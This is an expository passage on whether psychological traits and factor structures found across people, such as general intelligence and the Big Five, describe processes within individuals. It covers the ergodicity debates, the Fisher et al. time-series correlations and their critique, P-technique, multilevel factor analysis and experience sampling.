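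They also work through a test question. Einstein sees the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, holds it in memory, tries out rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence doesn't appear in this account. If it were shorthand for how well all these steps work, they argue, it would refer to different processes in different people. John and his equally intelligent nephew Peter may both fail a question, John because he forgets the patterns and Peter because he cannot rotate shapes in his mind. Putting both failures down to "low intelligence" would not explain either of them.

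From this analysis they derive three kinds of psychological attribute.

| Kind of attribute | Structure over time within a person | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Locally homogeneous | The same in everyone, and the same as across people | Arousal or anxiety at a given moment |
| Locally heterogeneous | Different from person to person | Distress, if it is a single dimension in some people and several in others |
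| Locally irrelevant | None, because each person's level is constant | A perfectly stable trait |

Group data can test theories about processes inside individuals only if the attribute is locally homogeneous, and Borsboom and colleagues expected few attributes to be. They found it "slightly embarrassing" that psychologists, after a century of research, could not say whether a given trait was locally homogeneous. For attributes that are not, they concluded, a standard factor model supports causal claims about the differences between people but not about what produces any one person's behaviour.

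### The exchange with Weinberger

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger disputed this in 2015, using Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which $X$ causes $Y$ if setting $X$ to a new value would change $Y$. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) reports his argument that a cause in a population must be a cause in at least one subpopulation, and therefore in at least one person. So if intelligence causes test scores, there must be at least one person whose score would change if their intelligence were changed.

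Simple arithmetic supports Weinberger, because the effect in a population is the average of the effects in its members, and an average cannot differ from zero if every effect is zero. He answers the objection about constants with the sentence "Within-subjects variation is not required for there to be within-subjects causation", which Godman and Bellander quote in *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology* and say they struggle to interpret. But a door that stays locked all year can keep burglars out, and it does so if they would have got in had it been open. Weinberger seems to be right that a constant can be a cause, and the 2003 paper went too far. Observing a person over time, however, will provide no evidence that a constant trait is a cause.

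His conclusion is modest, however, because an average effect can hide large differences between individuals, as it can in a randomised trial. In *Causal processes in psychology are heterogeneous*, Bolger, Zee and colleagues analysed four experiments with repeated measurements and argue that researchers wrongly dismiss variation in people's responses as error. So even if extraversion causes somebody to go to parties, it need not have that effect on a particular woman.

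Borsboom objects to an earlier step, the idea that changing John's factor score means changing something in John. A factor score is purely relative, so a score of 1 on general intelligence means only that 84% of the population is below him. His score can fall from 1 to 0 because something damages his brain, but it can also fall because the population's average rises by one standard deviation while John stays the same. Both count as interventions on his score, but only the brain damage takes place inside him. Whether John smokes, by contrast, does not depend on anyone else. A factor score is more like a sporting result. Vincenzo Nibali won the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France by finishing first, and he could have lost it without riding any slower if someone else had ridden faster.

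Suppose a test has a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and a loading of 0.7 on the factor. John's factor score of 1 gives him an expected result of 57, which is 0.7 standard deviations above the mean. If the population's average on the factor rises by one standard deviation, the average result also rises to 57. John is now exactly average, so both his factor score and his standardised test score have fallen to 0, as the model requires. But he still gets 57. Borsboom accepts that the outcome has to be relative as well, and regards this as harmless because factor models can always be standardised. It is a problem for party-going, because McCrae and Costa set out to explain how often a man goes to parties. If he goes to two a week, extraverts moving to his city would not by itself make him go to fewer.

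If the population's average rises because other people become more intelligent, the change takes place inside those people, and Weinberger can say that they are the individuals his argument is about. Borsboom's alternative avoids this reply only if the average rises through a change in the population's membership, without any member changing.

Borsboom claims only that a causal interpretation without any change inside a person is logically possible, and his reply does show this. He does not find the interpretation "desirable, plausible, or sensible". Researchers who look for genes for intelligence, or test whether antidepressants relieve depression, are hardly interested in people's ranks. He and Weinberger disagree less than it first appears, because both accept that the usual causal claims about traits concern what happens inside people. Weinberger holds that anyone who treats a factor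 as a cause is committed to such claims, whereas Borsboom argues that the factor model provides no evidence for them.

### A factor with no common cause

A clear factor can also appear in a population when no common cause exists in anyone. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, an account of intelligence in which separate abilities help one another grow. For instance, a child with a good memory picks up words more easily, and a larger vocabulary makes new facts easier to remember.

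A simplified version with four abilities is enough to show the effect. Each ability $x_j$ settles at a level that depends on the person's own resources for it, $K_j$, plus a boost from the other three:

$$x_j=K_j+m\sum_{k\neq j}x_k$$

Let the four resources vary across people with equal variance and no correlation, and let $m$ be 0.2. Solving the four equations gives

$$x_j=\frac{K_j+0.5\,(K_1+K_2+K_3+K_4)}{1.2}$$

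Every ability now depends on all four resources. Each pair of abilities correlates at 0.67 across people, and a single factor with four loadings of about 0.82 reproduces all six correlations exactly. A researcher would report a strong general factor, but the simulated people have only four unrelated resources and the links between their abilities. The term the abilities share is just the sum of those resources.

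The two accounts imply different results when someone improves one ability directly. If a common cause produces all four, training a child's memory does not change the other three. In the mutualism example, adding one unit to the child's resources for memory raises memory by 1.25 units and each of the other abilities by 0.42. Similarly, a shy man who forces himself to go to parties might make friends, receive more invitations and come to enjoy conversation, without any inner extraversion causing the change. So a person's behaviours can be linked and change together even if no common factor inside the person connects them. The links may be stronger in one person than in another, or missing.

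Borsboom offers some evidence for preferring mutualism as an account of intelligence. Children's thinking often develops in jumps, such as when they grasp a new rule or begin to master grammar, which does not look like a smooth rise along one dimension. This is evidence against a simple common cause, but it does not show that mutualism is the right alternative. Both accounts reproduce the correlations, so the correlations alone cannot distinguish between them.

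### From group patterns to theories of individuals

Borsboom and Haslbeck defend the use of group data on the grounds that a pattern that fits two theories may still rule out many others. A theory about individuals usually has consequences for populations too, so researchers can state the theory as a computer model, simulate many people who obey it, and compare the simulated population with the real one. If the patterns differ, the theory of the individual needs to change. Researchers made the case against smoking in roughly this way.

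Their most detailed example is a model of panic disorder in which bodily arousal makes a person feel threatened and feeling threatened increases the arousal, so a pounding heart can escalate into a panic attack within minutes. An early version implied that everyone who had panic attacks would also develop persistent worry and avoid certain situations. But a large survey included people who had occasional attacks and no further symptoms. The modellers therefore added another component, people's beliefs about whether they can cope with a threat without fleeing. A comparison between people led them to revise a theory about what happens inside one person.

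The method needs theories with definite consequences, and Borsboom and Haslbeck warn that theories stated only in words, such as "extraversion causes party-going", are usually too vague to have them. Group data have therefore constrained theories of traits rather loosely so far, and are compatible with both a common cause and a network of mutually reinforcing behaviours. It is also harder to draw conclusions about individuals from theories of differences between people. A theory that genetic differences cause differences in intelligence assumes that some process in each person connects genes with test answers, but it does not specify the process. Borsboom and Haslbeck conclude that such a theory cannot explain how one person's performance varies over time.

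### Prediction and scientific kinds

Many uses of trait scores need no theory of the individual. Van Bork and colleagues accept that a factor can serve simply to reduce a long questionnaire to a few numbers, which researchers then use to predict something else. Godman and Bellander cite evidence that Big Five scores predict political behaviour, including voting and attitudes to immigration. They also cite evidence that general intelligence at age 11 predicts school achievement at 16, accounting for between 20% and 60% of the variance depending on the school subject (correlations of about 0.45 to 0.77). The intelligence result would hold even if intelligence were a different mixture of processes in every child.

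Prediction of this kind does not extend to the effects of changing an individual case. In the car analogy, an insurer can set premiums by sportiness without looking at an engine. But the insurer can't use those premiums to predict what will happen if an owner fits better brakes, because they are based on comparisons between unaltered cars.

Godman and Bellander ask whether factors like these are scientific kinds, the categories a science should favour when classifying its subject matter. Some philosophers judge this by how well a category supports prediction and generalisation, and the Big Five and general intelligence have a strong claim by that standard. Others require the members of a kind to share something that explains this success. In psychology, most people expect that to be a property of the individual, so that two extraverts have something in common besides their scores. The factors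 fail this second standard, at least on current evidence, because the structures researchers have found within individuals do not generally match those found across people.

Psychologists could give up the present factors and search for kinds within individuals, as Molenaar recommends. Godman and Bellander think this may produce few generalisations. They also think a pattern in one person's diary may not come from the person, since a year of entries will reflect the seasons and a week of entries will reflect the time of day.

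Alternatively, psychologists could keep the factors but stop expecting them to describe individuals. An earlier paper by Borsboom and others suggested that the same level of intelligence might have a different physical basis in each person, and might even occur in an extraterrestrial that thinks with a hydraulic system. Godman and Bellander object that giving up the expectation doesn't explain why people with such different internal workings should resemble one another in school or at work. They also suspect that the factors owe part of their success to being mistaken for descriptions of individuals. Political scientists, for example, adopt the Big Five largely because they want to study the effects of something in the voter.

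Godman and Bellander find neither option satisfactory and suggest that psychologists pursue both for now. That seems sensible, since the two kinds of research serve different purposes. An employer who selects applicants by conscientiousness needs only a reliable forecast, which group data can provide. A therapist who wants to make one client more conscientious also needs to know what else would change in that client, and successful forecasts about other people don't establish that.

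## Time-series studies that compare groups with individuals

Researchers can check whether a group pattern holds within people by measuring the same people many times and analysing the answers both across people and person by person. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) did this with six existing datasets in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, the paper that Adolf and Fried's letter answered. They found that people differ a great deal in how their moods and symptoms rise and fall together, although the paper's most striking figures are partly due to sample size.

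### Using each answer twice

Five of the samples recorded moods or symptoms:

- 78 people, 43 of them with an anxiety disorder or depression and 35 healthy, rated items such as worry on a scale from 0 to 100, four times a day for 30 days.
- 83 people with personality disorders reported their mood once a day for about three months.
- 63 people in a trial of an antidepressant and 64 in a trial of mindfulness therapy rated their mood up to ten times a day for six days before treatment began.
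- 535 people in a Dutch diary project rated their mood three times a day for 30 days.

The remaining sample came from a sleep laboratory. It had about 925 readings of heart rate and respiratory sinus arrhythmia (the rise and fall of heart rate with breathing) for each of 69 people. Most of them had post-traumatic stress disorder, panic disorder or both.

Fisher and colleagues used every answer twice, once in a person's time series and once in a cross-section of people. In the sample of 78 people, this gave them 78 time series with an average of 130 observations each, and 78 cross-sections of 78 people each. They computed the correlation between two variables in every series and every cross-section, then compared the two sets of correlations.

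They also allowed for the tendency of moods to persist from one survey to the next, known as autocorrelation. For each person they predicted every rating from the previous ratings of both variables,

$$Y_t=\beta_1Y_{t-1}+\beta_2X_{t-1}+e_t$$

and then correlated the leftover parts $e_t$ of the two variables. The table gives the average correlations, with their standard deviations (SDs) in brackets. "Positive and negative mood" stands for scales that average several pleasant or unpleasant feelings.

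| Variables | Within persons | Within persons, autocorrelation removed | Across persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.47 (0.23) | 0.41 (0.22) | 0.75 (0.07) |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.71 (0.08) |
| Fear and avoidance of activities | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.19 (0.21) | 0.46 (0.11) |
| Heart rate and sinus arrhythmia | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.18 (0.13) | −0.39 (0.08) |
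| Positive and negative mood, personality disorders | 0.05 (0.23) | 0.04 (0.21) | 0.01 (0.09) |
| Positive and negative mood, antidepressant trial | −0.33 (0.28) | −0.31 (0.24) | −0.26 (0.07) |
| Positive and negative mood, mindfulness trial | −0.58 (0.21) | −0.55 (0.19) | −0.50 (0.09) |
| Positive and negative mood, low arousal, Dutch diaries | −0.46 (0.21) | −0.42 (0.22) | −0.66 (0.07) |
| Positive and negative mood, high arousal, Dutch diaries | −0.39 (0.22) | −0.37 (0.22) | −0.43 (0.08) |

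Fisher and colleagues count the average correlations as agreeing in four of these nine comparisons, all of which relate positive mood to negative mood. That count depends on how autocorrelation is treated. In the raw data, the two heart correlations differ by only 0.04, which is as close as some of the pairs they count as agreeing. The difference grows to 0.21 only after autocorrelation is removed.

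The three largest gaps in the raw data are all in the sample that mixed patients with healthy people. Patients with depression tend to report more of every symptom than healthy people do, which raises the correlations across people but doesn't affect the correlation within any one person. The cross-sectional correlation of 0.75 between depressed mood and loss of pleasure understates this contrast, because it still contains some within-person variation. If both ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.7 and the pooled within-person correlation were 0.47, the correlation between people's average ratings would be 0.87. A sample of only patients, or only healthy people, might well have shown a smaller gap.

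### The spread of cross-sectional correlations

In the raw data, the SDs of the within-person correlations were 2 to 4 times as large as those of the cross-sectional correlations, with an average ratio of 2.84. The ratios for the scores themselves were larger, from 3.8 to 13.2. Fisher and colleagues concluded that the social and medical sciences may overestimate the accuracy of their group statistics. They called it "alarming" that only 68% of individual correlations fell within a range that should hold 99.7% of them according to the group data.

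Ellen Hamaker and Oisín Ryan objected in a 2019 letter, *A squared standard error is not a measure of individual differences*. A standard error is how much an estimate from a sample tends to vary by chance, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Each cross-section gives one estimate from dozens of people, so the SD of these estimates is a standard error. The SD of the within-person correlations differs because it includes real differences between people.

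The figures for depressed mood show the effect of sample size. Fisher and colleagues report an SD of 22.01 at the individual level and 2.77 at the group level. Suppose 22 is the amount by which a typical person's ratings vary from one survey to the next. The average of a cross-section combines 78 such ratings, and their ups and downs largely cancel. The same people appear in every cross-section, so their long-run averages add nothing to the variation. If their ups and downs are independent of one another, the cross-sectional averages should have an SD of

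$$\frac{22}{\sqrt{78}}\approx 2.5$$

which is close to the reported 2.77. The ratio of the two SDs should then be about the square root of the number of people. In this sample the square root is 8.8 and the reported ratios run from 7.0 to 9.9. In the sample with personality disorders it is 9.1, and the ratios are 9.3 and 9.1. The match is much poorer elsewhere. The mindfulness trial has ratios of about 4 where the square root is nearly 8, perhaps partly because fewer people contributed to its later cross-sections.

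The same reasoning covers the correlations. For $n$ independent pairs of scores, the standard error of a correlation $r$ is roughly

$$\frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

For the mindfulness trial, with a correlation of −0.50 and 64 people, this gives 0.09, the same spread that Fisher and colleagues found. For low-arousal mood in the Dutch diaries, it gives 0.075, and they found 0.07. When they repeated the heart analysis with 900 cross-sections, the spread barely changed, from 0.08 to 0.09. This is expected of a standard error, which depends on the number of people in each cross-section and not on the number of cross-sections.

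The comparison of 68% with 99.7% therefore has little meaning. A range of three standard errors shows where the correlation from another sample of the same size is likely to fall, not where individuals' correlations will fall. With four times as many people in each cross-section, the range would be half as wide and would contain only about 38% of the individual correlations, even though those correlations would not have changed.

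The original team replied in the same journal with *REPLY TO HAMAKER AND RYAN* (Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia, 2019), subtitled "Within-sample temporal instability in cross-sectional estimates". The subtitle fits the data, since the same participants give somewhat different correlations on different occasions. But this instability would shrink in a larger sample, so it cannot be used to measure how much people differ.

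### How much individuals differ

The objection leaves the spread among individuals standing, though that spread contains sampling error too. With 130 independent observations and a correlation of 0.47, the standard error is

$$\frac{1-0.47^2}{\sqrt{129}}\approx 0.07$$

If everyone had the same true correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure, the 78 estimates should therefore have an SD of about 0.07. Their actual SD was 0.23. Variances add, so the true correlations have an SD of about

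$$\sqrt{0.23^2-0.07^2}\approx 0.22$$

If the true correlations followed a bell curve, 95% of people would have one between roughly 0.04 and 0.90. Low mood and loss of pleasure almost always occur together in some people and are nearly unrelated in others.

Autocorrelation makes this calculation approximate, because successive ratings of a lasting mood carry less information than independent ones. If each rating had a correlation of 0.5 with the same rating in the next survey, 130 observations would carry as much information as about 78 independent ones, and the standard error would rise to 0.09. Sampling error could explain the whole spread only if each series carried as little information as about a dozen independent observations. When Fisher and colleagues removed autocorrelation, the SD fell only from 0.23 to 0.22, which also suggests that autocorrelation explains little of the spread.

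The matched design also makes their ratio of 2.84 modestly informative. When each person's series has about as many observations as each cross-section has people, chance alone would make the two sets of correlations vary by about the same amount. A much wider spread among individuals is then a sign that people differ, but the ratio doesn't measure by how much.

This could matter in practice for fear and avoidance, which had an average within-person correlation of 0.23. After the same allowance for sampling error, a bell curve would put about one person in seven below zero, meaning they avoid activities slightly less when they are more afraid. Fisher and colleagues point out that the standard treatment for phobias, repeated contact with the feared situation, is based on the assumption that less avoidance leads to less fear over time. They want researchers to test whether people with no link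 between the two fail to respond to this treatment.

That is a reasonable study to run, but the correlations don't predict its result. A woman who is hardly ever afraid has little variation in fear to correlate with anything. Another may avoid a situation so successfully that she seldom feels afraid, and her correlation would be low even though she organises her life around avoidance. Exposure could help either of them despite what their correlations suggest.

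### Structures that overlap

Studies of this kind go back at least to 1993, when Bernhard Schmitz and Ellen Skinner repeatedly measured schoolchildren's effort and sense of control and analysed the data both across children and for each child separately. The links between effort and control differed from child to child, so the pattern across the class could not be used to infer the pattern in each pupil.

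In *Differences in the Between-Person and Within-Person Structures of Affect...*, Annette Brose and colleagues (2015) compared how people's feelings group together as a whole, instead of comparing one pair of variables at a time. They concluded that the structure found across people differs in degree from the structure found within one person. This fits the mood correlations in Fisher and colleagues' samples, where the average within-person correlation was often close to the group correlation, but individuals varied widely around that average.

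The gap looks larger for mental abilities. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* (Lundh, 2023) describes a study in which 101 young adults performed nine cognitive tasks on 100 occasions, so that the researchers could look for the general factor of intelligence in each person's results. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* reports that this factor, which dominates the differences between people, seems to explain far less of the variance within one person.

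The method that gives that paper its name looks for the parts of a structure that the two levels share. It searches for weighted combinations of the variables and compares how much each one varies between people with how much it varies within them. The first step rescales the data so that every combination has a total variance of 1. If $B$ is the table of covariances between people after this step and $W$ the table within people, then

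$$B+W=I$$

where $I$ is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A combination with a variance of 0.8 between people must therefore have a variance of 0.2 within them, and a single analysis sorts the combinations from one extreme to the other. Those near 0.5 matter equally at both levels. The method calls them ergodic, in a looser sense than Molenaar's.

Suppose, for example, that honesty and kindness correlate at 0.6 between people and −0.2 within a person, and that each has an intraclass correlation of 0.5. Two-thirds of the variance in the sum of the two scores is then between people, compared with a quarter of the variance in their difference. People would differ from one another mainly in how good they are overall, while one person would vary from day to day mainly in how honest they were relative to how kind.

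### Measuring the information lost

Hudson Golino, John Nesselroade and Alexander Christensen (2025) developed the ergodicity information index, which estimates how much information a researcher loses by representing every individual with a single structure estimated from the whole population.

To calculate the index, the researcher first builds a network for each person by estimating how fast each variable is changing at each moment and linking two variables if their rates of change are still related after accounting for the other variables. The same procedure applied to everyone's data together gives a population network. The index compares the complexity of the collected individual networks with that of the population network. Complexity here means roughly the length of the shortest description, which a computer can approximate by compressing the data. A hundred identical networks compress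 to little more than the size of one, because the computer can store the network once and note the repetition, a saving that isn't possible with unrelated networks. A higher index means that the population network leaves out more of the information in the individual networks.

Sampling error in short, noisy series would also make people's networks look different. Golino and colleagues therefore add a test that compares the observed index with the values expected from an ergodic process. Both datasets they tested, one on personality and one on the brain, were non-ergodic. They then sorted people into groups with similar networks. Some of these groups came closer to ergodicity than others, so a shared structure described their members better.

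A single index cannot show which feature of the data differs between the group and individual levels. *Beyond Structure and Change*, which covers four studies of children's intellectual development, assesses variability, structure, dynamics and averages separately, because agreement on one doesn't guarantee agreement on the others. It treats its cut-offs for "high" or "low" ergodicity only as rough guides. Its main evidence is the size of each discrepancy, the margin of uncertainty around it, and a comparison with matched data with no real effect. The comparison guards against mistaking a standard error for a difference between people.

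### From group results to claims about individuals

Few psychologists run checks like these. As mentioned earlier, Speelman and colleagues reviewed a year of journal articles and concluded that most researchers assume ergodicity. According to Lundh, John Richters examined 39 longitudinal studies from the first 2019 issues of eleven leading journals. All 39 began with a question about the characteristics of individuals, moved "abruptly and without comment" to statistics computed over the whole sample, and then discussed the results as if they again concerned individuals.

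According to a history that Lundh cites, nearly all studies in experimental psychology journals before the First World War reported results for particular people, whom they identified by name, letter or initials. The focus on populations came later, along with questionnaires, and originated in government statistics on matters such as crime, suicide and poverty.

Richters's main example is a correlation of 0.34 between marital discord and antisocial behaviour. He lists seven possible causal explanations for it, and researchers usually try to find the right one. Richters objects that different explanations may be right for different people, and he calls the correlation "theoretically uninterpretable". In one marriage, quarrels might drive the husband to fight in bars. In another, the husband's aggression might frighten his wife into avoiding quarrels, which would reverse the association.

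The objection holds for causal explanation, but Richters has not shown that these families are so mixed. The correlation also remains useful for prediction.

Experiments raise a similar problem, even though random assignment establishes causation for the group. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) call it the "group-to-person generalizability problem" and illustrate it with a contest in which a crowd guessed the weight of an ox. The crowd's average guess was correct, at 1,197 pounds, but only one person had guessed that number. "People judged the ox's weight perfectly" would therefore be a poor description of what the people did. They argue that experimental psychologists make statements like this whenever they average participants' responses and largely ignore the variation between them.

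*Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* reports that people with mood disorders, as a group, have higher levels of the hormone cortisol. But when researchers followed 30 individuals over time, the relationship between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person.

Speelman and McGann (2020), in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, propose that researchers look at the range of individual behaviour and report how pervasive an effect is, for example by writing "70% of participants were slower when distracted" instead of "participants were slower when distracted". This is a clear improvement on the average alone, but simple counts have the same problem as Fisher and colleagues' SDs. Suppose distraction slows every participant by exactly 20 milliseconds, and each person's measured effect has a standard error of 40 milliseconds. About 31% of participants will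 then appear to be faster when distracted, although none are. The count would also be about 31% if the measurements were perfect and the true effects varied around 20 milliseconds with an SD of 40. To tell these cases apart, researchers need many trials from each participant in both conditions, so that they can estimate the error in each person's result and subtract it from the spread.

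## Experience sampling of Big Five states

Most of the series that Fisher and colleagues analysed recorded moods and symptoms. To test whether the Big Five factors appear within one person, researchers use experience sampling to collect repeated ratings of all five as momentary states. The five factors tend to reappear when researchers pool many people's fluctuations, but often don't when they analyse one person at a time.

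### How researchers measure a state

*How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality States?* (Lindner, Stieger and colleagues, 2023) used a typical design. Its 962 adult participants received four prompts a day on their phones for six days. Each time, they rated themselves over the previous 30 minutes on ten pairs of opposite adjectives, two for each factor. The pairs were "shy – outgoing" and "quiet – talkative" for extraversion, and "insensitive – empathic" and "distrustful – trusting" for agreeableness. The average of the two ratings is the person's state score for that factor at that moment. People miss many prompts, and these participants answered about 14 of the 24 surveys on average.

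State scores can be hard to interpret because the same answer can express different traits in different situations. *Assessing Personality States* (Horstmann and Ziegler, 2020) defines a personality state as the expression of a trait in a particular situation, and gives the example of someone who agrees with "I am dancing wildly". At a party this probably expresses extraversion, but if a professional dancer gives the same answer at an audition, it may express conscientiousness. An item can therefore belong to different factors at different moments, even for the same person.

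Horstmann and Ziegler also reviewed 24 studies of such states. Researchers most often checked their scales by averaging each participant's answers and testing the averages, which doesn't show whether a single momentary score is reliable. Some questions also don't apply at some moments. *What Happens When You Add a 'Not Relevant' Response Option* describes an experiment with 248 people in which those who could answer "not relevant" often did so, and how often depended particularly on how social the situation was. Ordinary scales don't offer this option, so a man alone at his desk has to rate how empathic he has been for the past half hour. If he gives a habitual answer, we learn nothing from it about how his empathy fluctuates.

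### How much of the variance lies within persons

Lindner and colleagues found a mean intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.23 for the five states, so about three-quarters of the variance lay within persons. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier ICCs ranging from 0.18 to 0.33, but reports higher ones in its own two studies.

| Study | People | Lowest ICC | Highest ICC |
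|---|---|---|---|
| Phone surveys over six days (Lindner and colleagues) | 962 | 0.16, extraversion | 0.26, neuroticism and agreeableness |
| Six weekly group discussions by video (Bauditz and colleagues) | 186 | 0.29, extraversion | 0.56, agreeableness |
| Phone surveys in five waves about five months apart (Bauditz and colleagues) | 1,596 | 0.48, extraversion | 0.58, agreeableness |

Extraversion varies most from moment to moment in all three, and agreeableness is among the steadiest. The overall level of the ICC is much less consistent. Lindner and colleagues excluded people with mental health disorders, which probably narrowed the differences between participants, especially in neuroticism. Bauditz and colleagues' phone surveys used three items per factor instead of two, and longer scales contain less random error. Neither difference seems large enough to explain why the ICC for extraversion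 was three times as high. It's safer to say that people vary a great deal around their own averages than that most of the variance always lies within people.

Some of the variance within persons is measurement error. In the group discussions, the agreeableness scale had an internal consistency of only 0.41 for momentary deviations, so its two items often moved separately. Within-person variance made up 44% of the total, so only about 18% of the total (0.44 × 0.41) was fluctuation that the two items shared. For extraversion the figure was about 50%. Lindner and colleagues report higher reliabilities for within-person change, from 0.72 for openness to 0.83 for extraversion. Low reliability weakens correlations, so the ratings of two states can correlate weakly even when the states are closely linked within a person.

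### Averaging the correlations of 22 people

In 1998, Peter Borkenau and Fritz Ostendorf published an early test of the five factors within persons. They had 22 people rate themselves every day for 90 days on 30 adjectives chosen to represent the Big Five. They computed the correlations among the adjectives over the 90 days for each participant, then averaged the 22 tables of correlations and factor-analysed the result. The five factors resembled the Big Five found across people.

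The structures of individual participants were less tidy. The psychologists Beck and Jackson cite this study among those suggesting that most people's structures do not match the Big Five.

Both results can come from the same diaries because averaging reduces noise but also hides real differences between people. With 90 independent days, a correlation near zero in one person's diary has a standard error of about 0.11. The mean correlation across 22 people has a standard error of about 0.02 as an estimate of those people's average. But if the true correlation between two adjectives averaged 0.4 and varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.3, it would be negative in about two of the 22, and the averaged table would not show this.

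### Factor analysis of one person

Molenaar and Campbell went back to the Borkenau and Ostendorf diaries and analysed participants one at a time. This is Cattell's P-technique, which in its basic form works as follows:

1. One person answers the same items on many occasions.
2. The researcher removes any steady trend, because two items that both rise over three months will correlate even if their daily ups and downs are unrelated.
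3. The researcher computes the correlation between every pair of items across the occasions.
4. A factor analysis of these correlations gives the number of factors and the loading of each item on each factor.
5. The researcher compares these loadings with those of other people, or with the loadings found across a population.

Lundh reports that some participants had two factors, some three and some four, and that the items loaded on them in different patterns. Molenaar and Campbell concluded that the Big Five structure does not apply to the variation within each person.

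The method needs a long series. Thirty items form 435 pairs, and if all the true correlations were zero, about 22 pairs would still show a correlation beyond ±0.21 over 90 independent days. Successive days are rarely independent, and an autocorrelation of 0.5 would raise the standard error of a correlation from 0.11 to about 0.14. A five-factor model has about 140 loadings to be estimated from these correlations.

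P-technique also ignores delayed effects, such as a quarrel that makes someone less trusting the next day. This may matter less than it seems, since *The recoverability of P-technique factor analysis* (2009) describes simulations in which the method accurately recovered the parameters of processes with such effects. Molenaar had earlier developed dynamic factor analysis, which models the delays but requires more parameters.

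Some of the variety in Molenaar and Campbell's results must be due to sampling error, though how much is unclear. A participant may also lack a factor because little happened to reveal it. If a woman's openness hardly changes for 90 days, her diary cannot contain an openness factor, although her openness items might correlate in the usual way if her openness did change. One could check for these effects by simulating 22 people who share a single five-factor structure, giving each a 90-day diary with realistic variances, and counting how often the analysis finds only two, three or four factors. Without such a comparison, the number of factors is weaker evidence of individual differences than large and repeatable differences in the loadings.

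### Multilevel factor analysis

Most experience-sampling studies collect too few surveys per person for P-technique. Multilevel factor analysis pools the participants instead. It divides the covariances among the items into a table for people's averages and a table for momentary deviations, and fits a factor model to each:

$$\Sigma_B=\Lambda_B\Phi_B\Lambda_B^{\top}+\Theta_B \qquad\qquad \Sigma_W=\Lambda_W\Phi_W\Lambda_W^{\top}+\Theta_W$$

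Here $\Sigma_B$ and $\Sigma_W$ are the covariances between and within persons, $\Lambda$ contains the loadings, $\Phi$ the covariances among the factors, and $\Theta$ the variance specific to each item. If $\Lambda_B$ and $\Lambda_W$ match, the same items form the same factors at both levels. The factors can still be related differently at each level, because $\Phi_B$ and $\Phi_W$ need not match.

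Pooled results for the Big Five favour the familiar five-factor structure. In three samples totalling 1,041 people, a model with five factors both between and within people fitted daily ratings well, although some of the scales had low reliability. *Assessing Personality States* introduces the questionnaire that Bauditz and colleagues used in their phone surveys. It reports evidence for the intended structure from 1,725 people who completed 18,905 surveys, about 11 each.

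Good fit is weak evidence for a particular number of factors. *Examining the Dynamic Structure of Daily Internalizing and Externalizing Behavior* studied inward problems, such as anxiety, and outward ones, such as aggression, using 9,041 observations from 101 people. Its best model had two factors between persons and four within them. Yet two common measures of fit, the RMSEA (misfit relative to the model's complexity) and the CFI (improvement over a model with no correlations), were good at both levels for every solution, including a single factor. On the stricter chi-square test, every model passed between persons and failed within them, largely because the test has little power with 101 people and a great deal with 9,041 observations. This difference in power may also explain part of the difference between two factors and four. *On the importance of being clear about the level of analysis*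 (Büchner, Ewert and colleagues, 2024) found two factors for self-compassion at both levels.

The five states probably correlate differently within a person than across people, because daily situations affect several states at once. Lindner and colleagues found that people at work were more conscientious than usual, but also more neurotic and less agreeable. With friends, they were less neurotic and more extraverted, open and agreeable, but about as conscientious as usual. Moving between work and friends therefore tends to make a person's extraversion, openness and agreeableness rise and fall together, and to push conscientiousness and agreeableness in opposite directions. Across people, however, conscientiousness tends to go with higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism.

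Even a perfect fit to the pooled deviations would not show that individuals share the structure. The proof by Kelderman and Molenaar still applies, because independent differences in people's loadings cancel in $\Sigma_W$ as they do in a cross-section. Multilevel analysis removes differences between people's averages but leaves those between their structures.

Schock, Hausinger and Pletzer (2024), in *Downscaling with benefits*, started from these differences. They searched 4,976 diaries from 73 people, about 68 each, for sets of items with similar loadings within and between persons. They then tested the selected items on 5,123 diaries from 71 other people. Factor structures differed from person to person, but some narrow aspects of personality had a comparable structure at both levels. Because they chose the items for their similarity, the result shows that comparable scales are possible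 but doesn't show that ordinary questionnaires are comparable across levels.

### Mood and self-presentation

The ratings might rise and fall together mainly because of mood rather than personality. Most of the adjective pairs have a good end and a bad end, so a man in a bad mood may rate himself as tense, quiet, distrustful and careless because he feels bad about himself in general. If mood accounted for a fifth of the variance in each of two ratings, they would correlate at 0.2 even if they had nothing else in common.

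A constant wish to look good raises all of someone's ratings by a similar amount, which can create a correlation between people's averages. This effect disappears when researchers subtract each person's own average, so only a wish that changes from one survey to the next can create a correlation between states within a person. *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?* (Wundrack, Prager and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that a habit of choosing the ends of the scale makes people appear more variable than they are. But this habit spreads out the ratings of any two states being compared, so it should change their correlation much less than their variances.

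Mood alone cannot explain the pooled five-factor results, because a single shared influence would produce one good-or-bad factor. Word meaning is harder to rule out. Someone who rates himself as quiet will usually also rate himself as shy, because the words overlap in meaning. If researchers choose several near-synonyms for each factor, they are likely to find those factors within persons too. The correlations among the factors depend less on synonyms, and mood could affect these correlations most.

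Researchers can measure mood separately and control for it. Bauditz and colleagues cite work in which doing so weakened or removed several links between states and people's perceptions of their situation. But this control may remove too much. Neuroticism scales consist mostly of questions about feelings, as Horstmann and Ziegler note, so controlling for bad mood removes much of the neuroticism as well. Wundrack and colleagues suggest adding short audio recordings from daily life, which would let researchers compare a person's ratings with how much they talked and how many positive words they used. If talking and friendly speech were linked in such recordings, mood could still explain the link, but mood's effect on self-ratings could not.

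### A trait as a distribution of states

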